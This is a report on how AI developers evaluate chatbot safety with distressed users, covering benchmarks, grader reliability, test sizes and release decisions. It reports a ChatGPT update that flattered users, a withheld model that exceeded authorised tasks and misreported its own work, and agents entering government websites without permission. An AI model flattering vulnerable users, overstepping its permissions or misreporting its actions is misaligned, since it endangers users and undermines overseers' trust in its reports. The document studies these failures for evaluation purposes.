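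### Turning the rule into a score

Staff turn a rule into a test by pairing it with conversations and deciding what earns or loses points. For the user who gave away their dog, clinicians might award five points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts and two for offering a crisis line, and subtract eight for writing the letter without comment. A reply that drafts a warm letter and adds a crisis line number at the end would score minus six, while one that asks about suicidal thoughts but gives no number would score five.

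Those points reflect a judgement. If the clinicians had awarded eight points for the crisis line and taken away only two for the letter, the first reply would score higher, six to five. A developer can settle the dispute about cautious replies through the scoring without anyone noticing, so the people who set the points should record their reasons.

MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI published on 23 September 2026, is the company's largest public test of this kind. More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop it. OpenAI argued that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which left out everyday stress, difficult relationships and people worried about someone else. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item, the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and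 5,262 weighted criteria, written with clinicians from 22 countries. That would be about four criteria per conversation, roughly the level of detail in the example above.

The test's range is an improvement, because a model that handles only emergencies well may become so cautious that it is useless to someone who is merely sad. OpenAI wrote the test and makes some of the models that people will rank with it, but it made the test open, so outsiders can challenge the criteria. However, any developer can also train a model on the published conversations, and a high score may then reflect memory more than judgement.

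### Single prompts and hard cases

In the simplest test, staff send the model one message and grade its reply. They can run thousands of these tests overnight and repeat them exactly on the next version. The tests catch obvious failures, such as a model giving dangerous information when asked, but models now pass nearly all of them. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* warns that such tests can overestimate a model's competence and hide failures that matter for safety. They also can't test whether a model remembers details from earlier in a conversation.

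Test results also depend on what the grader looks for. In an October 2025 addendum to GPT-5's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests), OpenAI used a measure called "not_unsafe", which is whether a reply avoids content that the company's policy forbids, so a vague and unhelpful reply can pass. OpenAI also introduced separate sets of test conversations for emotional reliance and for delusions, psychosis and mania, and compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model.

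Developers collect cases that are likely to make a model fail so that each test gives them more information. For the results it announced that month, OpenAI used automated grading on more than 1,000 such conversations in each of three areas. Clinicians separately graded the new model against the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Undesired replies, as judged by clinicians (new GPT-5 against GPT-4o) | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, by automated grading (August GPT-5, then October) |
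|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 replies) | 50%, then 97% |

The August model's 73% failure rate applies to these cases, which are harder than ordinary use, and not to all users with delusions. The way OpenAI chose the cases could also exaggerate the improvement. If staff collect 1,000 conversations in which the current model replied badly, a new model of the same quality will do better on them because it will fail in somewhat different places. The effect on OpenAI's scores depends on which model's failures the staff collected, and OpenAI did not specify this in its announcement.

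The clinicians found less improvement than the automated grader measured. On delusions and mania, the automated scores imply that substandard replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians found a 39% fall. The two comparisons used different starting models and probably different conversations, so they don't contradict each other. But a company that published only its automated scores would make the improvement look larger. OpenAI also estimated falls of 65% to 80% in live use, which is closer to what matters but relies on software to find the relevant conversations.

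### Long conversations and safety summaries

To test a long conversation without putting anyone at risk, developers usually have a second model play the user. Staff write a profile that describes the simulated person's troubles and sets out what the person will reveal and when. The model under test is not shown the profile and has to infer the person's situation from the conversation.

Scores drop when tests become longer. Claude Opus 4.5, which did almost perfectly on single messages, responded appropriately in 86% of Anthropic's longer scenarios. When the company had it continue real conversations that users had started with older versions of Claude, it responded appropriately 70% of the time. This test is demanding because the model has to continue from replies it might never have written and tends to stay consistent with them. The three sets differ in difficulty as well as length, but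 a developer that had tested only single messages would have formed a much more favorable view of the model's performance.

A model playing a patient may be more articulate or cooperative than a person in crisis. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared its simulated patients with 50 real conversations between people and an AI system called Amanda, and found that the language overlapped considerably. But the original studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison is little evidence of how realistically the simulated patients talked about suicide. The simulated conversations also lasted at most 20 turns, while some of the real conversations in lawsuits ran for months.

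Danger may also build up across separate conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced safety summaries to address this. When a conversation contains something serious, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note. ChatGPT can use the note later if a serious concern comes up, and OpenAI keeps it only for a limited time. If a user said on Monday that their family would be better off without them, and on Thursday opened a new conversation to ask for the letter, the note would give ChatGPT a reason to check on them first. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to consider, and for how long.

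OpenAI tested this on simulated high-risk situations. Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe replies 39% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% more often in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the related training increased safe replies by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

OpenAI did not say how often the model had replied safely before the change, which makes the improvements hard to judge. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% safe replies to about 70%, or from 70% to 97%. The old rate in suicide and self-harm cases was at most 72% (100 divided by 1.39), because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. ChatGPT without the summaries therefore failed in more than a quarter of those cases on OpenAI's own hard tests.

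OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as a risk for days over something they never said. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred in everyday chats. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about the few whose notes are wrong. The notes cover self-harm and harm to others but not yet delusions or emotional reliance, which may build up even more slowly.

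### How far clinicians and automated judges agree

All these scores depend on a grader. Clinicians are the obvious choice, but the clinicians OpenAI used agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In a study by Vowels and colleagues, six clinicians, some still in training, rated 151 simulated conversations, with at least three ratings for each. Any two clinicians gave the same answer 89% of the time across the main items about the model's replies.

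That looks much better than OpenAI's figure, but agreement depended heavily on the question. The clinicians agreed 98% of the time on the model's clinical judgement, but nearly every model did well in that area, so they would often have agreed by chance. They agreed only 66% of the time on how severe a patient's suicide risk was. In the example of the letter, what the model should do depends on whether the user may be at risk or is in immediate danger, and policy writers cannot expect clinicians to be unanimous about that.

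Most large tests use a language model as the judge instead. The K-Bench judge, a fixed version of GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus 94% of the time. Vowels and colleagues conclude that it applied the standard more consistently than the clinicians did.

This comparison favours the judge. A consensus of several people is wrong less often than one person's opinion, so anyone will match it more often than they match a colleague. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, independently. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time, but a fourth clinician, no better than the rest, will match the majority 88% of the time. That gap of six percentage points is close to the five-point gap in K-Bench. The judge may therefore be about as good as a clinician, which is still useful, but the figures don't show that it is better.

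*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health? (2026)* compared four automated judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings and found that the judges systematically inflated scores. They were reliable on whether a reply was informative or gave useful guidance, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety, which a well-being team most needs to measure.

A developer can reduce this problem by having clinicians regularly regrade a sample, especially replies that the judge passed. It can also use judges from several companies, in case a model overlooks faults in replies that resemble its own. *HealthBench-Psych (2026)* used three. K-Bench used GPT-4o both to play the patient and to grade the conversation, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of that model because it flattered users. Using the same judge for every model does at least make their scores comparable.

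### What outside evaluators have found

A company's own results are limited because the company writes the rules, chooses the conversations and decides what to publish. System cards only partly solve this problem. According to *HealthBench-Psych*, the model reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now include OpenAI's HealthBench, but an overall medical score can hide how a model responds to distress. *HealthBench-Psych* therefore picked out the benchmark's 610 conversations relevant to mental health and ran 20 models on them. The best models were statistically tied, though some refused to answer more often than others.

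The largest independent evaluation, by Transluce, covered 14 behaviours across more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. Over 30 clinical experts helped to define the behaviours. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are less clear-cut. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots.

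Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, the connection that software developers use, whereas most people use an app with extra safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. The apps displayed banners with crisis resources but were not otherwise generally safer, so tests through an API are a fair guide to how current models talk. GPT-4o and other old models are harder to judge because Transluce could no longer test them in the apps where people had used them.

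K-Bench covers a wider range of developers. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models from 14 providers, in 125 configurations, on the same 200 scenarios about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse, plus some with no risk. They keep the scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them. Some of the researchers come from Kivira Health, a British company, and one has since moved to OpenAI.

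Their most useful finding is that many models can apparently recognise a crisis and sound kind without finding out how bad it is. Clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100, but risk exploration, which means asking about the danger and about what might protect the person, averaged only 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93. This matters for the dispute over cautious replies because fuller support depends on exploring risk. Telling a model to behave like a therapist helped the weaker ones most, while giving models more time to reason did not help on average.

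*35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports results from DistressBench, a test by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a crisis but gave no referral in 35% of conversations. The problem was worst in longer exchanges, where models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports the same pattern, apparently from the same research.

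A finding that a third of conversations included no referral is hard to reconcile with one of nearly perfect clinical judgement. The tests used different scenarios and may also define success differently. A model that asks two or three questions before suggesting a crisis line would do well on risk exploration but could fail a test that requires the number by a certain point. Anyone comparing such results needs to know whether each test scores a model higher for asking questions first or for giving the number early.

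The same caution applies to broader rankings. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues combined 26 benchmarks in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviours in 69% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53%. Emotional support was a common strength, and the models differed much more in how well they avoided harm than in how helpful they were. But their ranking changed with the simulated user's age and the weight given to each benchmark.

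OpenAI has published a stricter standard for teenagers, but it evidently did not satisfy Common Sense Media. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the group had found failures in five key areas after extensive testing.

### How many conversations a test needs

Even a well-designed test can miss a dangerous change if it uses too few conversations. Suppose the current model gives unsafe replies in 9% of difficult conversations and its proposed replacement does so in 11%, a rate more than a fifth higher. A team tests each version on 1,000 separate conversations and happens to get exactly those rates, with 90 failures for the current model and 110 for the replacement.

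Chance alone would produce some difference between two equally safe models. Its typical size is the standard error, which for two independent groups of 1,000 is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134,

or 1.34 percentage points. The observed difference of two points is about 1.5 standard errors. By convention researchers treat a difference as real only above 1.96 standard errors, a limit that equally safe models would exceed 5% of the time. The team would therefore report no significant difference. If the true rates are 9% and 11%, a test of this size will detect the change only about one time in three.

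To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team needs about 3,500 conversations per version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.02² ≈ 3,500.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference half as large would require roughly four times as many conversations.

The team can compare the two versions more precisely, without adding conversations, by running both on the same ones. Suppose that both models fail in 70 of 1,000 conversations, only the old one fails in another 20, and only the new one fails in another 40. The totals are still 90 and 110. The 70 shared failures show only that some conversations are hard, so the team can ignore them and ask whether a split of 40 to 20 could easily be luck. The standard error is the square root of 60, or about 7.7, so the difference of 20 is about 2.6 standard errors. This is good evidence that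 the new model is worse, even though the same totals looked like noise before.

The number of conversations in a test can overstate how much evidence it provides. If a team runs each of 100 simulated users ten times, the 1,000 conversations still cover only 100 users, and a model that mishandles one of them will probably do so repeatedly. Transluce's 50,000 conversations come to about 650 for each model variant, or roughly four for each simulated user. That is enough to show that the newest models reinforce delusions far less than GPT-4o did, but not to distinguish two models that differ by a point or two. The leading overall scores in K-Bench were 0.01 points apart, so their order is not evidence that one model is better.

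Testing many behaviours makes false alarms more likely. If a team checks 14 independent behaviours and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it has about an even chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has got worse. The team can set a stricter limit for each behaviour, which requires more conversations, or repeat the test on new conversations whenever a behaviour raises an alarm.

Reading "no significant difference" as "equally safe" is the more dangerous mistake. In the test with separate conversations, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.6 percentage points in the rate of unsafe replies to a rise of 4.6 points, which would mean 50% more unsafe replies. A team should therefore decide in advance how large a rise it would tolerate, and keep testing until it can rule out a larger one.

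## Deciding whether to release

A limit on how much worse a new model can be only protects users if exceeding it stops the release. A test result that stops a release is called launch-blocking. Managers can weigh any other result against the model's gains in coding or popularity and release the model anyway.

OpenAI has written rules for this decision when a model might help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It has published much less about how it decides when the concern is how a model talks to people in distress. A developer that wanted a full procedure for mental health would have to settle five questions before anyone saw the results:

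- Who presents the evidence? The people who ran the tests should do so themselves, because a product manager's summary may leave out their doubts.
- Which results are launch-blocking? One example would be a rise of more than one percentage point in unsafe replies to suicidal users.
- Who may overrule a block? This should be one named executive, who gives reasons in writing.
- What does the company record? It needs at least the results, any objections and the replies to them.
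- What triggers withdrawal? The company needs a limit on harm in live use, and an older version that is safe to restore.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI staff called HH is the best-documented case of a release decision going wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in a single model and evaluate the result. During training, several reward signals score the model's replies, for example on whether they are correct or whether users like them, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

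For HH, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the score, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only half, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

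HH then went through four main checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
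| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI says only the safety evaluations could block a release. None of the four checks measured sycophancy. Company researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers overrode a specific warning. A written record of the objection and the reply to it would have shown how specific the warning was.

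OpenAI launched HH because trial users had liked it, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The users' approval was weak evidence in HH's favour and may even have been evidence against it. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model is more likely than a sound one to win an A/B test. Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidate updates are sycophantic, and that sycophantic updates win the test 90% of the time and sound ones 60%. Then 18 sycophantic updates and 48 sound ones would win, so a winning update would have a 27% chance of being sycophantic, compared with 20% before the test.

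Suppose that expert testers feel uneasy about 70% of sycophantic models but only 10% of sound ones. They would be uneasy about roughly 13 of the 18 sycophantic winners and 5 of the 48 sound ones. An update that wins the A/B test but makes the testers uneasy would therefore have about a 72% chance of being sycophantic. These numbers are invented, but managers who reason this way would take the testers' concerns more seriously after a favorable A/B result. OpenAI instead gave more weight to the A/B result.

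The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It could act quickly partly because the fault was obvious. For example, when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

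The rollback was less complete than it appeared. OpenAI told users that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", but it was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic.

The clearest failure was the decision to launch. Training will sometimes produce a bad model, and no set of tests covers everything, but OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its testers were uneasy, and it had no measurement to show that they were wrong. A short delay would have let staff build a rough test. Managers instead relied on good results from tests that did not measure sycophancy. The withdrawal step also failed, because OpenAI had no recent version that was both capable and free of the fault.

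### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches when indirect measurements or testers' impressions raised concerns, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. The list of reasons did not include mental health, although the company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and said this use would become a larger part of its safety work.

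Three months later, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model without standard pre-release tests for delusions or emotional reliance. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company created those tests for its October update, and the August version of GPT-5 did badly on them. OpenAI had again released a model with a serious weakness it was not yet measuring, though GPT-5 was still safer than the model it replaced.

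GPT-5.1, released that November, was the first real challenge to the promise, because OpenAI had the tests by then and some of the results got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the more conversational version, Instant, with the October model. Instant did slightly worse on the hard test conversations about delusions and mania, but slightly better in an early A/B test with real users. On emotional reliance, it did slightly worse in both. It still did better than the August model on both subjects, and *GPT 5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes* points out that results changed much more between August and October than with the move to GPT-5.1.

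OpenAI released the model and continued to investigate. This did not break the promise, since a company can treat a problem as potentially blocking and still judge a particular decline too small to matter. But two measurements pointing to greater emotional reliance deserve more attention than either alone. The release also came soon after Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The timing does not prove that commercial pressure affected the decision, but it makes a limit fixed in advance more valuable, because people would have less reason to suspect the company of changing it.

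Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reported that the next model, GPT-5.2, scored higher than earlier ones on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* then reported another decline, with the score on hard self-harm conversations falling from 92.3% to 89.5%. The failure rate on these conversations therefore rose from 7.7% to 10.5%, an increase of more than a third.

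OpenAI reported that it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when real users tried GPT-5.3 Instant, and said it would investigate why its two kinds of test gave different results. Trials with real users are more realistic, but they are poor at detecting changes in rare events. Suppose 100,000 people try each version, and the old one gives an undesirable reply to one person in 10,000. The company should expect about 10 cases with the old version and 13 with one that is a third worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI warned in its account of GPT-5.1 that such measurements had wide error bars.

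More recent results are better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every safety evaluation with challenging prompts, and improved significantly in conversations where signs of self-harm emerge only gradually. It also did better on all six tests for users under 18, including the one for emotional reliance. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included sections on MentalHealthBench and on simulated conversations with difficult users.

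OpenAI has therefore kept the measurement part of its promise, and it discloses results that make a new model look worse. Outsiders have less reason to believe that such results can stop a launch, because the company released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 despite declines and did not specify in its accounts of them how large a decline would have prevented release.

### The reminder to take a break

Developers may also have to decide whether to release a safeguard. The proposal to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break lapsed in 2025, when some OpenAI employees thought the study of heavy users that supported it was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company took up the idea only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected. ChatGPT was encouraging breaks in long sessions by November 2025, and OpenAI listed the feature among its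 protections for teenagers in September 2026.

As its critics said, the study could not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. But the company was deciding whether to try an inexpensive reminder that users could ignore and that it could remove within a day. Trying such a reminder requires much less evidence than limiting how long people may talk.

While trying the reminder, OpenAI could also have collected better evidence by showing it to half of the people in long sessions and comparing how soon the two groups stopped and how they felt a week later. The company was already running similar A/B tests to choose between versions of GPT-4o. A developer that requires a rigorous study before adding a safeguard, but launches a new personality because trial users like it, will tend to add risks faster than it reduces them.

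Making someone responsible for mental-health risk would have helped here, and so would a deadline. If product managers had to accept, reject or test each proposed safeguard within a month, a proposal could still fail, but not because nobody responded to it.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI took far longer to decide about adult mode, a plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced it in October 2025, saying that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). There is a reasonable case for the plan, since adults may legally read and write erotica and a company has no obvious right to disapprove. The mental-health concern is how users might be affected by a fictional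 partner that replies, remembers past conversations and is always available.

Altman announced the planned feature on X without telling his staff, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said it would ask its new expert council how erotica might affect users' well-being, so it had publicly committed before hearing the answer. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes the feature as text-only and first intended for release at the start of 2026.

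When OpenAI briefed the council that January, its members unanimously objected. They argued that the feature could make people emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age-detection system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that error rate held for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

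The Wall Street Journal reported that in January OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She had opposed the plan. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says her dismissal was unrelated to any concerns she had raised. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone.

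Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Whatever the reason, colleagues who saw an opponent of the plan dismissed may be slower to oppose the next plan. A company could reduce that risk by having a board committee review the dismissal of anyone with a formal role in release decisions. The review would also protect the company if the dismissal was justified.

In March 2026, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely but said that it was still coming. The Next Web (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that some employees doubted whether the feature fitted the company's mission, and that investors questioned risking OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI had also just listed lawsuits among the main risks to its business.

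This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to stopping a launch on mental-health grounds. The council identified the risks correctly and early, but it is impossible to say how much its objection mattered, because OpenAI did not shelve the feature until some two months later, when it also had financial, reputational and technical reasons to delay. If adult mode had promised large profits, OpenAI might have launched it despite the council's unanimous advice.

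### When everyone approves

A review procedure can fail even if nobody objects. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Several departments and the company's chief ethicist had approved those guidelines.

At OpenAI, managers overruled the people who noticed the problem with HH. At Meta, the document had more approvals than most release decisions get, so a veto would have changed nothing unless one of the approving departments had used it. Each approver should therefore have to answer a specific question. A lawyer can confirm that a rule is legal without considering how a lonely 13-year-old would understand the chatbot's affection. If a child psychologist had to sign under that question on the approval form before the examples involving children could be approved, it would be harder for everyone to assume that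 someone else had checked.

The Meta case also shows why release procedures should cover written standards as well as models. Staff use these standards to decide which replies are acceptable, so if a standard mistakenly permits a harmful reply, every later test can count that reply as a success.

### The model OpenAI held back

In 2026 OpenAI twice delayed or stopped a launch because of its own safety tests. In August it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework required safeguards in that case, and the company strengthened them before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

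OpenAI's decision about the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is more relevant to mental health. The company had planned to release this model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the tasks people had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

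Both tests measured how the model tended to behave, as sycophancy tests do. So OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release because a model's behavior had worsened, without proof that the model had the knowledge to cause a catastrophe or that anyone had already been hurt.

GPT-5.1 had also done worse than its predecessor on some tests of behaviour, and OpenAI released it. Differences between the two cases may justify the different decisions. GPT-5.1's decline was slight and statistically uncertain, whereas a model that exceeds its instructions and hides that it has done so could do serious damage while working unsupervised. OpenAI was also under much more pressure in September 2026. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and had paused training of its most advanced models. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next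 day. A well-being team cannot count on similar pressure to support its case when its own results are bad.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. His concern applies even more to mental health, since a company free to hold a model back is also free to release it.

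There is no well-known case of a developer holding back a model because of how it treated people in distress, but a developer may have rejected a model that did badly with suicidal users without announcing it. Before OpenAI chose HH, it reduced many candidates to a handful, partly on safety scores, and it publishes no system card for a candidate it drops. Developers could show that mental-health results matter by occasionally describing a candidate they rejected and the result that decided it.

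### A veto or advice

A well-being team needs a veto to block a release that management wants. The testers who doubted HH and the council that opposed adult mode could only advise.

The strongest reason to give the safety team a veto is that product staff would then have to persuade it that a model is safe. A team that can only advise has to persuade managers that the model is dangerous, and the evidence is often inconclusive because harmful replies are rare and tests are small. Whichever side has the burden of proof will lose many of these uncertain cases. A veto would also give product managers good reason to consult the team early, when the model's training is easier to change.

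A veto also has drawbacks. A team responsible only for preventing harm may block too many releases, because it gets blamed when a model hurts someone but gets little credit when a model helps. Delaying a release can also hurt the people the team wants to protect. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave more specific advice, though it missed harmful patterns in longer conversations. Blocking GPT-5 until OpenAI fixed that weakness would have left people using GPT-4o.

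Whether to wait depends partly on how quickly the company would notice a mistake. Suppose the current model gives 9,000 unsafe replies a week. Its replacement has an 80% chance of reducing this to 6,000 and a 20% chance of raising it to 15,000, and one more week of testing would show which. If the new model is better, waiting results in 3,000 unsafe replies that releasing it would have prevented, so the expected increase from waiting is 80% of that, or 2,400. If the new model is worse, releasing it now adds 6,000 unsafe replies a week until the company withdraws it, so the expected increase from releasing is 20% of that, or 1,200 a week. This reaches 2,400 after two weeks, so the company should release the model now if it would catch the fault sooner than that, and otherwise finish the test.

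OpenAI began withdrawing HH within days because users noticed the flattery at once, but it took about five months to respond to the problem of delusions. The power to hold a release is therefore more useful against harms that build up slowly and that users do not report, such as delusions and emotional reliance, than against faults that thousands of people will post about on the first day.

Competition can weaken either arrangement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised rules for catastrophic risks allowed it to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Whatever its merits there, this exception would be a poor rule for mental health. Some rival is always likely to offer a more flattering companion, so the exception would nearly always apply.

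The best compromise is probably to give the safety team a limited veto. Test results beyond a preset limit would automatically block a release unless the chief executive lifted the block in writing. If the team had a concern but no measurement, it could hold the release for up to two weeks while it built a test. This would have delayed HH's gains in science and coding by at most two weeks. The team would also have to state how the delay would harm users, including those who would stay on a worse model in the meantime.

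A limited veto would still leave the team under pressure. A chief executive who has promised investors a launch date may lift every block, and a team that expects this may stop blocking releases. But each decision would leave a signed record that the board could read and a plaintiff might obtain, so an executive may think harder before signing than before ignoring a Slack message.

The power to delay a release is also valuable because withdrawing a model becomes harder once people are attached to it. Attachment can form quickly. When outside testers of a more humanlike OpenAI voice mode finished their early access in 2024, some told the chatbot "I'll miss you," according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By October OpenAI was accommodating them by letting customers choose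 a friendlier personality.

Their distress is a real harm, and it falls partly on the people the old model may have harmed most. A developer should not keep a dangerous model running for that reason, but it can usually prepare people by announcing a date, explaining what will be different, and training the new model to respond kindly to someone who misses the old one. If the model is causing acute harm, there may be no time for this, and the company should expect more people in crisis in the days after it switches the model off.

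## Finding and helping users at risk after release

After a release, real people talk to the model in private, and the developer has to work out which of them need help. Testers don't face this problem before release because they write the simulated users and know which ones are in danger.

Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided only in ChatGPT. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, found out months later, after Sophie's best friend asked to see Sophie's laptop and discovered a nearly 1,800-page exchange with the chatbot. Reiley says ChatGPT discussed her daughter's worsening suicidal thoughts and helped edit her suicide note (Giacomazzo, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*).

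Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for distress, so the company was unlikely to notice users at risk. But detection alone does not protect users. The Raines' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025).

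### From an automatic flag to outside help

OpenAI's procedure begins with software that scans conversations. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several tools, including classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It also lists hash-matching, which recognises copies of known illegal images. Hash-matching cannot detect distress, because each person describes it in different words, so OpenAI has to rely on models that interpret what the user wrote. Safety summaries can add warning signs from earlier conversations.

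OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that can send ChatGPT messages to a reasoning model when software detects acute distress, or to GPT-5 Instant when a quick reply matters more. The user gets a more careful answer and details of a local crisis line. No employee has to read the messages, so OpenAI can do this for every user the software flags.

The later steps involve people, and they differ according to whom the user may hurt.

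| Step | Signs of self-harm | Threats against others |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Safer reply | Crisis resources and, if needed, a different model | Refusal to help with planning |
| Human review | Before a notice to a parent | To dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further |
| Notice to family or friends | Parents of linked teenagers, and contacts whom adults have nominated | None in the April 2026 account |
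| Police or emergency services | Not for adults; for teenagers, OpenAI may share information with emergency responders | When the risk is imminent and credible |

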